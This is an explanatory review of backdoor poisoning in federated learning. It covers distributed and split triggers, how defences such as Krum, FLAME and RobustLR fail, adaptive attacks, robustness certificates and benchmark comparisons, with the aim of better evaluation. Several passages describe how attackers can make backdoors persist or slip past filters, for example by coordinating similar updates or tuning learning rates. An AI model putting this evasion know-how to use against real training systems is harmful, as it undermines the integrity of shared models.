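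The single attacker had the same disadvantage, since Lian and colleagues did not choose its number of passes separately either. With more training, it might have done better on the small networks, which would reduce the estimated benefit of adding attackers there. This applies to the 64.6-point gain and probably to the 83.4-point gain, since both come from the small Fashion-MNIST network. The objection is weaker for the CIFAR-10 estimates because all attackers there already used six passes, the highest number considered.

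Too little training might also explain part of DBA's failure on FEMNIST in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. That experiment used a small convolutional network on greyscale handwriting, and an ASR of 0.2% means the complete trigger had almost no effect. Repeating the test with attackers that train more would show whether splitting the trigger caused the failure.

### Single pieces that work as triggers

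The name "distributed backdoor" suggests that the model learns to recognise the complete trigger by combining its pieces. Xie and colleagues gave some evidence for this. In one example, none of the four pieces alone changed the model's classification of a handwritten 4, but the complete trigger made the model label it a 2. They also found that the complete trigger succeeded more often than any single piece, even though no client had trained on the complete trigger.

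These observations do not show that the model needs the combination. To test that, Lian and colleagues measured the ASR for every possible selection of pieces. With four pieces there are $2^4-1=15$ selections, from single bars to the complete trigger. They classified a model as needing all four pieces if the complete trigger reached an ASR of at least 80% and no smaller selection exceeded 20%. They tested 60 models of each type at the end of the attack window:

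| Result | Trained on pieces | Trained on the complete trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All four pieces necessary | 0 | 0 |
| One piece reaches 80% by itself | 19 | 0 |
| Complete trigger works, but neither of the above applies | 24 | 57 |
| Complete trigger stays below 80% | 17 | 3 |

The best single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's attack success rate in models trained on pieces, and 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. If the complete trigger succeeded 90% of the time, the best piece would succeed about 77% and 17% of the time, respectively.

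This fits how the attackers train. Each of them trains the model to associate one piece with the target label, and no training image requires the other three to be present. Each piece therefore works to some extent as a trigger on its own, and using them together adds a little more. In the models trained on pieces, the complete trigger's ASR was a median of 13.2 points above that of the best piece.

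The handwritten 4 is therefore not representative of split triggers in general. On MNIST, the complete trigger worked in 13 of the models that Lian and colleagues trained on pieces, and in 11 of those 13 a single piece reached 80% alone. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, since Lian and colleagues report the best piece and the other three can be much weaker.

The finding matters for tests of defences because a defence could block the complete trigger but leave a piece that still activates the backdoor. A test with only the complete trigger would not reveal the problem. None of the three repair methods that Lian and colleagues tried failed in this way, but they tested only a few configurations.

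Letting the pieces overlap made the backdoor more persistent. When each attacker trained on two neighbouring pieces, the ASR on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with separate pieces, and about the same as with the complete trigger. With 14 attackers, splitting the trigger into FCBA's combinations gave a small benefit over using the complete trigger. On ResNet-18, this benefit was 1.0 point at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. Using 14 attackers instead of one added 48.7 and 58.2 points at the same two stages.

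### Why the layout can reverse the result

All the main comparisons used DBA's compact layout. When Lian and colleagues moved the same four pieces to the corners of CIFAR-10 images, splitting became an advantage. On ResNet-18 after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's ASR went from 9.6 points below the complete trigger's to 16.6 points above it. The new layout raised the complete trigger's ASR by only 2.3 points, compared with 28.5 for the split trigger.

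With corner pieces, the split trigger was also stronger than the unsplit one in every seed on VGG-11, greyscale CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The advantage on GTSRB was only 1.5 points at the end of the attack and 2.6 points later. On the small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, splitting still appeared to weaken the attack greatly, but Lian and colleagues tested the corner layout there with only two training passes, so the earlier calibration problem may be responsible.

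The cause is unclear because moving the pieces to the corners changes both the distance between them and their position in the image, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

The original DBA paper reported the opposite, with low success rates on all three image datasets when the pieces were in the corners. Xie and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks, which process small areas of an image at a time, could not recognise a trigger spread so widely. This explanation is less convincing if the pieces work as separate triggers, because the network then does not have to connect them.

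The two experiments differ in several ways. Xie and colleagues used a few enlarged updates, while Lian and colleagues used ordinary updates over 200 rounds. The original test of layouts also covered only DBA, so a complete trigger in the corners might have done just as badly. The official DBA code includes settings files for all four datasets, so it should be possible to add that baseline and run both layouts under the original conditions. Until someone does this, the results from neither layout support a general claim about whether splitting helps.

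### Which parts of the claim survive

With DBA, several clients can implant a backdoor that responds strongly to a complete trigger none of them trained on, and four such clients usually do better than one client with the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues' experiments support both points, apart from some failures on small networks that were trained too little.

The evidence does not support splitting as the main reason for DBA's advantage. With the compact layout on CIFAR-10, the same attackers would have produced a more persistent backdoor with the complete trigger. Splitting seems to help in some other arrangements, so the claim is too broad but not entirely wrong. The evidence that splitting makes an attack harder to detect is also weak, because the original tests gave DBA more attackers, and Lian and colleagues found that defences did not generally accept split-trigger updates more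 often.

The evidence is firmer for the benefit of having four attackers instead of one and for the effect of compact pieces, because both findings come from the main experiments, whose settings Lian and colleagues fixed in advance. The findings on layout, longer training, 14 attackers and DBA's own schedule come from another 365 runs, which they added after seeing the main results and describe as exploratory. Each comparison has at most five seeds.

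The experiments also used only fixed image patches as triggers, and compared attack strength only under FedAvg without a defence. They do not show what happens with optimised triggers, semantic triggers such as a car's colour, or triggers split across a graph or over time.

### A checklist for later comparisons

Lian and colleagues recommend that papers on attacks by several clients report at least the following:

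- the number of attackers and how many took part in each round
- the attackers' full budget, and whether the comparison matches updates or pixels
- a complete-trigger baseline with the same attackers and the same layout
- the position of the pieces and the amount of training the attackers do
- the ASR for single pieces and for combinations of them, including after a defence
- the ASR after a period with only honest clients, with clean accuracy at every reported time
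- the share of malicious updates that a defence accepted
- results for each seed, and comparisons with strong attacks by a single client

Testing the pieces takes little compute, because it only requires running the finished model on more test images. But the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added piece, so ten pieces would give 1,023, and testing a sample of them would be more practical. The complete-trigger baseline takes more compute because it requires a separate training run for every seed.

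The checklist only requires papers to state how much the attackers trained, but the small-network results suggest that each version of an attack should also have the same opportunity for tuning, with settings chosen on seeds that are not used in the final results. Otherwise, a paper could follow the whole checklist and still report a 56-point penalty that mostly disappears with more training.

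## Testing a defence against several attacks and data sets

Researchers can compare two attacks by running only those two, but a claim that a defence is robust is harder to test because it also covers attacks that nobody ran.

### What a claim of robustness asserts

Calling a defence robust means that it keeps the attack success rate (ASR) low for every attack in some class, and that the model stays accurate. If $d$ is the defence, $\mathcal A$ is the class of attacks and $\varnothing$ stands for training without an attack, the claim is

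$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \mathrm{ASR}(d,a)\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{a\in\mathcal A\cup\{\varnothing\}}\mathrm{ACC}(d,a)\ge\gamma$$

where ACC is clean accuracy. Researchers should choose the limits $\tau$ and $\gamma$ before testing, and should say which triggers, schedules, shares of malicious clients and datasets the class includes. "Robust to backdoors" is too vague to test. "ASR below 10% for fixed patches on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% of clients malicious" is specific enough for someone else to refute.

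The claim uses the maximum because the attacker chooses the attack. These invented results for two defences show how an average can mislead:

| | Fixed patch | Edge-case | Split trigger | Optimised trigger | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 3% | 1% | 98% | 26% | 98% |
| Defence B | 30% | 32% | 28% | 34% | 31% | 34% |

Defence A has the better average, but anyone who knows about optimised triggers can defeat it almost every time. Its designers could improve the average by testing more weak attacks. Six more attacks with an ASR of 1% each would lower the average to 11% and leave the worst case at 98%.

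Since nobody can run every attack in a class, the highest measured attack success rate (ASR) is only a lower bound on the worst case. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence works against the whole class, but failed attacks only make that claim more plausible, however many are run. Each measured ASR should also be averaged over several seeds, because otherwise the highest value tends to come from a lucky run.

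### Krum, RobustLR and FLAME

Dao and colleagues ran five attacks against seven robust aggregation rules, with 10% of clients malicious and random participation over 300 rounds. The table shows six of the eight server rules they compared, including plain FedAvg. Each cell gives the mean ASR over the last 30 attack rounds, first on CIFAR-10 and then on FEMNIST.

| Server rule | Fixed patch | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
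|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2%, 65.2% | 37.8%, 0.2% | 46.6%, 91.6% | 96.9%, 60.1% | 100%, 97.6% |
| Krum | 5.1%, 0.2% | 1.8%, 0.1% | 32.5%, 96.5% | 31.9%, 3.4% | 100%, 100% |
| RobustLR | 11.3%, 0.2% | 23.4%, 0.3% | 2.8%, 0.0% | 64.5%, 0.2% | 60.8%, 73.9% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9%, 66.9% | 9.5%, 0.2% | 46.8%, 93.8% | 90.0%, 64.7% | 100%, 98.0% |
| RFA | 81.0%, 99.4% | 61.6%, 0.1% | 54.0%, 96.5% | 99.4%, 98.6% | 100%, 99.5% |
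| FoolsGold | 86.5%, 98.3% | 22.6%, 0.1% | 14.5%, 95.0% | 100%, 97.0% | 100%, 99.8% |

On CIFAR-10, every defence except RobustLR had a worst-case attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. On both datasets, the fixed patch had a much higher ASR against RFA and FoolsGold than against plain FedAvg, which has no defence.

Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to a set number of nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The number of neighbours depends on the assumed number of attackers.

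Krum stopped the fixed patch under random participation, but not when the attackers sent enlarged updates in a single round. Dao and colleagues attribute this failure to the enlarged updates lying close to each other, but that explains it only if attackers make up about half of the round or more. Suppose Krum scores each of ten updates by its five nearest neighbours. If six updates are malicious and nearly identical, each has five close neighbours and a score near zero, so Krum picks one of them. If only three are malicious, each has at least three distant honest updates among its five neighbours, so Krum picks an honest update.

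It is not clear how many attackers joined that round. Ten malicious clients would fill it, but the trimmed mean held the same attack to 0.8%, which suggests that honest clients took part too. On handwriting data, where 30 clients join each round, Krum held the single-round attack to 0.6%. Krum may therefore have failed on CIFAR-10 because the round had more attackers than it can handle, and not because of the size of their updates.

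RobustLR takes a vote on each parameter. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, give the server's learning rate for parameter $j$ as

$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}\ \ \eta & \text{if }\left|\sum_{k}\mathrm{sign}(\Delta^k_j)\right|\ge\beta\\[2pt] -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten clients and a threshold $\beta$ of 4, eight votes to raise a parameter and two to lower it give a net total of 6, so the server takes its usual step. Six votes to raise it and four to lower it give a net total of 2, which is below the threshold, so the server moves the parameter the opposite way. This reversal is meant to undo changes supported by only a few clients.

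RobustLR has the lowest worst-case attack success rate of the seven defences, at 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on FEMNIST, but its clean accuracy without attackers was 27.9%. Dao and colleagues list their accuracy figures under FEMNIST, but FedAvg's 74.8% is close to the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model, so it is unclear which dataset the figures describe. If they describe FEMNIST, the near-zero attack success rates against RobustLR on that dataset may occur because the model barely works.

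FLAME has three steps. The server clusters the updates by the angles between them and discards those it considers suspicious. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length $m$. Finally, it averages the updates and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{m}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where smaller values of the privacy settings $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give more noise. Benchmarks disagree about how well FLAME works, but in this one the fixed patch reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10 with FLAME and 58.2% without it.

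### High detection rates, successful attacks

For defences that filter out updates, Dao and colleagues also report recall, the share of malicious updates that the defence removed, and precision, the share of removed updates that were malicious. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the fixed patch first and IBA second in each cell:

| Defence | Recall | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0%, 81.8% | 83.0%, 81.8% | 12.2%, 100% |
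| FLAME | 11.5%, 11.1% | 4.1%, 4.1% | 84.2%, 100% |
| DeepSight | 10.4%, 1.2% | 6.7%, 1.2% | 68.2%, 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6%, 99.3% | 10.7%, 13.5% | 81.6%, 100% |

In rounds with at least one attacker, about 1.5 of the ten updates are malicious on average, so a server that removed updates at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision of 4.1% is well below this baseline, so it mostly removed honest clients. Its recall and precision imply that it removed about four updates per attacked round, which raised the malicious share from 15% to about 23%. This may explain why the attack did better with FLAME than without it.

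Multi-Krum looks far better, but Dao and colleagues gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round, and Multi-Krum removed exactly that many. This is why its precision and recall are equal, and why it never removed an honest update in a round without attackers. A real server would have to estimate the number.

Even with this help, Multi-Krum did not stop IBA. About 300 malicious updates arrived during the attack, and at a recall of 81.8% Multi-Krum would have let about 55 of them through, which may be enough to implant a backdoor. BackdoorIndicator's result is harder to explain by missed updates, because at a recall of 99.3% it would have let through only about two, yet IBA still reached 100%. If the server really discarded the rest, most of IBA's success probably came from a trigger that also fools an unpoisoned model, and better filtering can't fix that.

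BackdoorIndicator had high recall, but it also flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without attackers. A detector that rejects every update has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false alarm rate and the accuracy of the resulting model.

### Colour photographs and small grey images

With plain FedAvg, A3FL appears much weaker on FEMNIST's small greyscale images than on CIFAR-10. Its lifespan was 40 rounds on FEMNIST and 299 on CIFAR-10, and on FEMNIST it did worse than the fixed patch. Dao and colleagues attribute this to FEMNIST's images leaving less room to optimise a trigger. A3FL's patch has 75 adjustable values on CIFAR-10 (5 × 5 pixels in three colours) but only 16 on FEMNIST (4 × 4 pixels in greyscale).

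They extend this explanation to IBA, but IBA barely weakened on FEMNIST, where it had an ASR of 97.6% and a lifespan of 299 rounds. IBA can change the whole image, so it has 784 values to adjust even in a 28 × 28 greyscale image. The limit seems to apply to small optimised patches, not to optimised triggers in general.

Small grey images do not reliably protect against A3FL. On FEMNIST, a dataset of such images, A3FL's ASR was 98.6% with RFA as the server rule and 97.0% with FoolsGold. The server rule matters at least as much as the dataset, but anyone who tested A3FL only with FedAvg would conclude that the dataset limits the attack.

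Changing the dataset also reverses some conclusions about defences. Krum held the edge-case attack to 32.5% on CIFAR-10, but the attack reached 96.5% on FEMNIST. Multi-Krum's recall fell from 83.0% to 26.3% for the fixed patch and from 81.8% to 0.2% for IBA, even though the server was still given the number of attackers. DeepSight, by contrast, did much better on FEMNIST.

These differences are not all due to the images. The FEMNIST experiments also had 3,550 clients instead of 100, 30 clients per round instead of 10, a smaller network, 62 classes and a natural division of data by writer. Testing on both datasets can show that a result doesn't generalise, but finding out why requires changing one factor at a time.

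### What fifty papers on defences tested

Many papers test too little to reveal such reversals. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and recorded six common weaknesses:

| Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Reliance on MNIST | About 30% |
| Client data with the same make-up | About 50% |
| FedSGD, a slower training method than FedAvg | About 40% |
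| No test with large numbers of devices | 76% |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels | About 40% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

Only two of the 50 papers report how the defence affects individual clients, as the last row shows. Average accuracy can hide serious harm to a minority of clients. If 90 clients have 90% accuracy and the other ten have 40%, the average is still 85%. Defences that discard unusual updates can cause such harm, as Krum did in the edge-case experiments.

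The survey covers poisoning in general. In their own experiments, Khan and colleagues tested three defences against untargeted attacks only, usually with 20% of clients malicious. Their evidence is therefore only indirectly relevant to backdoors, and some of it may not apply.

They call MNIST intrinsically robust, for example, because untargeted attacks do little damage on such a simple task. But backdoors can work very well on it, as Lian and colleagues showed in their tests of complete triggers. Testing a backdoor defence only on MNIST is still too narrow, though not because the dataset resists backdoors.

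Khan and colleagues found that an untargeted attack had no effect even on plain averaging on StackOverflow, a text dataset with some 342,000 users. This finding on large numbers of devices, like Shejwalkar and colleagues' similar result, may not apply to backdoors. But Khan and colleagues' advice to test each defence against an attack designed for it applies to both untargeted and backdoor poisoning.

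### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to get past a specific defence. For example, if the server removes updates that point in unusual directions, the attacker can add a penalty for unusual directions to its training and accept a weaker backdoor in order to pass the filter. Testing against a standard list of attacks can't replace testing against an adaptive one, because the listed attacks usually predate the defence, and the defence's designers may have built it around the traces those attacks leave.

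Dao and colleagues assume that attackers do not know which rule the server uses. This makes their comparison fair across defences, but it also means that a low ASR in their tables is not evidence that a defence works against an attacker who knows the rule.

Fang and Chen showed in 2023 how much the choice of attacks can matter when testing a defence. They tested seven defences of three kinds against two older attacks, DBA and Neurotoxin, and a new one that they adjusted to some of the defences. On Tiny ImageNet, the older attacks failed or soon faded against all seven defences, while the new attack got past six of them and the weaker settings of the seventh. The older attacks may have been weak on that data set anyway, so their failure doesn't prove that the defences stopped them. But researchers who tested only those two attacks could have concluded that all seven defences were robust.

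Bulyan was the one partial exception among the aggregation rules. It first selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then keeps only parameter values that a majority of them support. It requires at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so with 20 clients it should tolerate up to four. The new attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.4% with two attackers but 61.2% with four, so Bulyan failed with a number of attackers it should have tolerated. However, it was designed to stop attacks on overall training, which is a different guarantee from keeping out a backdoor.

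The value of an adaptive test depends on how hard the tester tries to break the defence, and designers testing their own defence have little reason to keep trying after the first attack fails. A convincing test should show that the attack works with the defence switched off, report the variants that failed, and tune the attack as thoroughly as the defence. Even then, a failed adaptive attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack in the setting tested.

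### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that covers a whole class of attacks, and it replaces the search for stronger ones. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for backdoors in federated learning. In each round, the server averages the updates, limits the length of the whole model's parameter vector and adds random noise. After training, it makes $M$ noisy copies of the final model, which vote on every test input.

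The vote has to be clear enough to rule out chance. If $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the vote shares of the two most popular labels, the server calculates

$$\underline{p_A}=\hat p_A-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}},\qquad \overline{p_B}=\hat p_B+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of error. With 1,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the margin is 5.9 percentage points. If 800 copies vote "car" and 150 vote "bird", the bounds are 74.1% and 20.9%, and the server can issue a certificate. If the votes are 520 and 450, the bounds overlap and the server abstains.

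The certificate guarantees that the prediction for this input would have been the same without the poisoning, as long as the attackers changed their training examples by less than a given radius. The radius is larger when the vote is more decisive, and it also depends on the number of attackers, the share of data they poison and the training that follows.

This guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

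- It covers attackers who each poison once, all in the same round. It does not cover repeated poisoning over 300 rounds.
- It applies to one test input at a time, so a paper has to report how many inputs receive a certificate and at what radius.
- It does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If an optimised trigger already fools the unpoisoned model, the poisoned model can give the same wrong answer with a valid certificate.
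- Beyond the radius, it says nothing either way.

The certified radius can be small compared with an ordinary trigger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 5 × 5 colour patch that changes each value by 0.5 has a length of about 4.3. In one comparison with 20 clients and three attackers, *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a radius of 0.15 and accuracy of 71.6% for CRFL, against 4.54 and 76.8% for its own method. With ten clients and four attackers, CRFL's radius was negative, so it certified nothing. The larger radius would be a big improvement if both radii are measured on the same scale and against the same attackers.

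More noise gives CRFL a larger radius but lowers its accuracy. Fang and Chen found that CRFL stopped their attack in most rounds only when the noise cut accuracy on the main task by nearly half compared with FedAvg. In that test, CRFL could meet the worst-case definition's limit on ASR or its limit on accuracy, but not both.

Another approach certifies robustness to a given number of malicious clients rather than to triggers of a given size. It trains many models on different subsets of clients and combines their predictions by vote. This guarantee better matches what an attacker can do, since someone who controls a client can send any update, but the approach can require training hundreds of models.

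### Do recent defences meet these demands?

FAROS and TrojanDam are two recent defences with very different test programmes.

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that finds the group of clients whose updates are most alike, averages that group's updates and keeps the updates closest to the average. The filter also exaggerates differences between updates, more strongly when they are all similar. With 200 clients, 20 of them taking part in each round, the highest ASR in the paper's main results was 3.78%, compared with 16.12% for Scope, the defence FAROS builds on.

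That worst case covers only three attacks: model replacement, a variant that penalises unusual updates, and an edge-case attack that stays close to the shared model. Hu and colleagues discuss DBA, A3FL and 3DFed but test none of them. One of the three attacks reached only 13.9% on CIFAR-10 with plain FedAvg, so reducing that figure to 3.4% is weak evidence that the defence works.

The FAROS paper reports no attack designed against FAROS itself. The obvious one to try is for several attackers to send similar updates so that they become the trusted group, much like the clustering that seems to have defeated Krum. Some results in the text also don't match the table. FAROS's ASR for the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 is 4.67% in the text but 2.67% in the table, and Multi-Krum's ASR for another attack is 46.76% in the text but 26.76% in the table.

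In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) come much closer to testing a worst case. Before each round, their server trains the shared model on unrelated images with random labels, which occupies the parts of the network that ordinary training leaves free and that a backdoor would otherwise use. The server does not try to identify attackers. They tested the defence against twelve combinations of trigger and training method, two attacks with optimised triggers, and groups of attackers, using three image datasets and three degrees of unevenness in the clients' data.

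With one attacker in every round, TrojanDam held the twelve combinations on CIFAR-10 to at most 22.6%. The two attacks with optimised triggers reached 30.8% and 36.0%. The second attack reached more than 80% against every other defence in the comparison, so TrojanDam did far better, but its worst result was still 36.0%. That figure may be too low, because the optimised attacks ran for 100 rounds, while the others on CIFAR-10 ran for 600.

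Dai and colleagues also designed two attacks against TrojanDam. In one, the attacker knew which parts of the network the server protects and avoided them, which raised backdoor accuracy to 19.7%, compared with 10.0% for a similar attack without that knowledge. In the other, the attacker sent very large updates and reached 18.9%. Neither attack used an optimised trigger, so the natural next test is to combine one with knowledge of the defence.

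The result also depends on which unrelated images the server uses. In one test, backdoor accuracy was 23% to 29% with varied photographs and 65% to 72% with handwritten characters. Clean accuracy was 90.2% without an attack and 86.7% to 89.0% in long attacked runs, depending on how many unrelated images the server used.

The same experiments show that the matrix needs to cover more than triggers. Under FoolsGold, a single Neurotoxin attacker reached 75.4% backdoor accuracy, but the attack reached only 10.7% when 20% of the clients in each round were malicious, because FoolsGold detects clients that resemble each other. Under FLAME, raising the attacker's learning rate from 0.025 to 0.04 cut backdoor accuracy from 88.8% to 12.3%. An attacker would keep the lower rate, so testing only the higher one would badly overstate FLAME's protection.

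### Triggers that look natural

Most tests of defences use artificial patches. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, instead edited photographs so that people appeared to wear sunglasses, or so that a small blue cap sat above a stop sign. Their attack, SABLE, also keeps malicious updates close to the shared model. They compared it with ordinary backdoor training that used the same triggers. These are the ASRs for a VGG-16 network, with ordinary training first and SABLE second:

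| Server rule | Hair colour, sunglasses trigger | Traffic signs, blue cap trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.6%, 91.7% | 96.6%, 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.7%, 83.6% | 97.8%, 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.1%, 94.5% | 63.4%, 98.4% |
| FLAME | 70.3%, 80.2% | 98.8%, 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 57.6%, 78.1% | 89.8%, 90.0% |

None of the defences has an acceptable worst case here. FilterFL, a recent backdoor filter, also reduced clean accuracy on traffic signs to 78.9% without attackers, compared with 96.8% for FedAvg.

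Herath and colleagues conclude that testing with patches alone can make defences look stronger than they are. This is plausible, but they did not run a patch alongside the natural triggers, so their experiments don't measure the difference. The experiments show that shaping the malicious update to stay close to the shared model helps the attack a great deal against Multi-Krum.

The set-up also favoured the attackers. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight joined every round. Without the trigger's ASR on an unpoisoned model, it is unclear how often sunglasses alone would make the model predict "black hair". The results justify adding a natural trigger to the tests, but they provide little evidence about systems with thousands of clients.

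### A minimum test set

The failures above suggest a small set of tests for any defence that claims to stop backdoors in image classifiers:

| Test | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | A fixed patch, an edge-case or natural trigger, and an optimised trigger | On FEMNIST, Krum held the patch to 0.2%, but the edge-case attack reached 96.5% and IBA 100% |
| Schedules | Random participation over many rounds, and enlarged updates from several attackers in one round | Krum's ASR for the same patch was 5.1% on one schedule and 75.8% on the other |
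| Datasets | Colour photographs, and a dataset that divides naturally among clients | Multi-Krum's recall for a patch was 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on FEMNIST |
| Adaptive attack | At least one per dataset, with the attacker's settings tuned against the defence | A small change in learning rate moved FLAME's result from 88.8% to 12.3% |
| No attack | Clean accuracy overall and for individual clients, plus the false alarm rate for filters | RobustLR's accuracy was 27.9%, and BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of honest updates |

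Every attack also has to be run against plain FedAvg, because an attack that fails without a defence can't show that the defence works. The number of attackers in the single-round test should not exceed the number the defence is claimed to tolerate. The unpoisoned-model control is essential for optimised triggers, because without it a weakness unrelated to poisoning would be counted as a failure of the defence.

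DBA is not on the list because it did not produce the highest ASR against any aggregation rule in Dao and colleagues' tests. If a paper claims that its defence stops split triggers, it should test the defence against DBA and against single pieces of the trigger. Claims about data other than images need at least one dataset of each additional type.

Three attacks, two schedules and two datasets make 12 combinations, and adding one adaptive attack per dataset makes 14. Running each with the defence and with FedAvg gives 28 configurations, and the runs without an attack add four. With five seeds each, these 32 configurations require 160 training runs, not counting tuning or unpoisoned controls.

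## What the benchmarks cover and whether they agree

Few research groups have the resources for 160 training runs for every new defence, and those that do still have to write or borrow code for each attack. With a benchmark, one team builds the attacks, defences and datasets once, and others can then test new methods under the same conditions. Since 2025, researchers have released at least four benchmarks that cover backdoors in federated learning. Their results agree on some points, such as the strength of optimised triggers, but conflict on FLAME, a well-known defence.

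### What a benchmark fixes and what it leaves open

A benchmark usually fixes the data split among clients, the number of attackers, how much they poison, the code, and the measures of success. If two defences get different scores under the same conditions, the attack settings or the data split can't be the reason.

Baoyuan Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench, the forerunner outside federated learning, in 2022. It covers ordinary training, where one party holds all the data. They ran eight attacks against nine defences and against no defence, with five poisoning rates, five networks and four datasets, or 8,000 combinations in all. BackdoorBench has no clients or rounds, so it can't test client participation, uneven client data or what happens after the attackers leave.

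Researchers who build a benchmark still decide which attacks to include, how carefully to tune each method and what the server is assumed to know. FLTrust, for example, is a defence in which the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the FLPoison benchmark, in which FLTrust had the lowest average attack success rate of all the defences on MNIST, at 18.8%. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, so they leave FLTrust out of their BackFed results.

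### Four benchmarks compared

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, August 2026), the newest of the four benchmarks, covers federated learning without a central server. It adapts defences designed for a central server and compares them with defences designed for peer-to-peer networks.

| | FLPoison | BackFed | TFLlib | BackDFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15, six of them backdoors | 14 | Six backdoors, plus untargeted attacks | Six backdoors, five untargeted |
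| Defences | 17 | 17 | None in the main runs | 14, of which 13 tested |
| Data | Images | Images and text | Images, text and tables | Images and phone-sensor features |
| Clients | Up to 50 | 100 to 660,120 | 100 | 20 by default |
| Participation | All clients, every round | 10 to 100 drawn at random | 10 drawn at random | All clients, every round |
| Malicious share | 10% to 48% in a separate test | 10% | 1% to 10% | 15% by default |
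| Code | Public, with settings files | Public, trains clients in parallel | Public, but the paper omits some attack settings | Public, with settings files |

BackFed's code includes 17 defences, but the paper's tables report attack results for 13. TFLlib includes six backdoor attacks, but only four run on text and tabular data. Bkd-FedGNN is a separate benchmark for graph data, which none of the others covers.

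Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list have a robust aggregation rule (Krum, Bulyan or both). TFLlib's runs without defences therefore represent a typical system, but they can't help anyone choose a defence.

Benchmarks that list the same dataset or method may not be testing the same thing. For FEMNIST, TFLlib uses ResNet-18, while BackFed uses the much smaller LeNet. SignGuard is a defence in FLPoison, but Chen and colleagues list it among their untargeted attacks.

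### FLPoison's main findings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested every attack against every defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven client data and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. In one method, FedSGD, clients send an update after a single local step. In the other, FedOpt, they train for longer first, as in FedAvg. Every client joins every round, so the attackers do too, which amounts to forced participation. These are the average ASRs for the six backdoor attacks across all defences:

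| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a complete trigger used by every attacker | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| DBA | 39.6% | 63.3% |
| Model replacement | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge-case | 59.7% | 40.5% |
| Neurotoxin | 52.2% | 25.5% |
| Alternating minimisation, which trains for success and stealth in turn | 43.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the success of BadNets partly to its simplicity. Attacks such as Neurotoxin have more settings, which may need retuning for each dataset and training method. The ranking therefore reflects how easy an attack is to set up as well as how strong it can be.

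On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum had the lowest average ASR of the defences, at 8.6%, followed by Krum at 9.0% and Bulyan at 11.3%. The average was 17.9% for FLAME and 57.9% for plain averaging. On MNIST, FLTrust and FLAME did best, while Multi-Krum had an ASR of 32.5%.

These averages may make the defences look safer than they are. They include label flipping, a simpler kind of poisoning that averaged only 9.1% on CIFAR-10. An average can also hide a single attack that gets past a defence, and FLPoison leaves out attacks with optimised triggers, which are the most likely to do so.

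Zhang, Liu and colleagues also combine accuracy and ASR into one score for a defence:

$$\mathrm{TDR}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+1-\mathrm{ASR}$$

A perfect defence scores 2, and only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. A defence could get that score by preserving all of the model's accuracy while leaving an ASR of 25%, or by stopping the attack completely while losing a quarter of the accuracy. Those outcomes are very different for an operator, so accuracy and ASR are more useful when reported separately.

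### Backdoors without a central server

In BackDFL's decentralised setting, each client keeps its own model and exchanges it with a fixed set of neighbours. After local training gives client $i$ a model $w_i'$, the client combines it with its neighbours' models:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\rho\,w_i'+(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{AGG}\left(\{w_j' : j\in\mathcal N_i\}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of neighbours, AGG is the aggregation rule or defence, and $\rho$ is 0.5 by default. Every honest client has to run the defence itself and sees only part of the network.

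By default, three of the 20 clients (15%) are malicious and each client has ten neighbours. On a random network, an honest client has about a 12% chance of having all three attackers as neighbours. About two of the 17 honest clients would therefore have neighbourhoods that are 30% malicious. This matters because Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest ASR among the honest clients, not the average.

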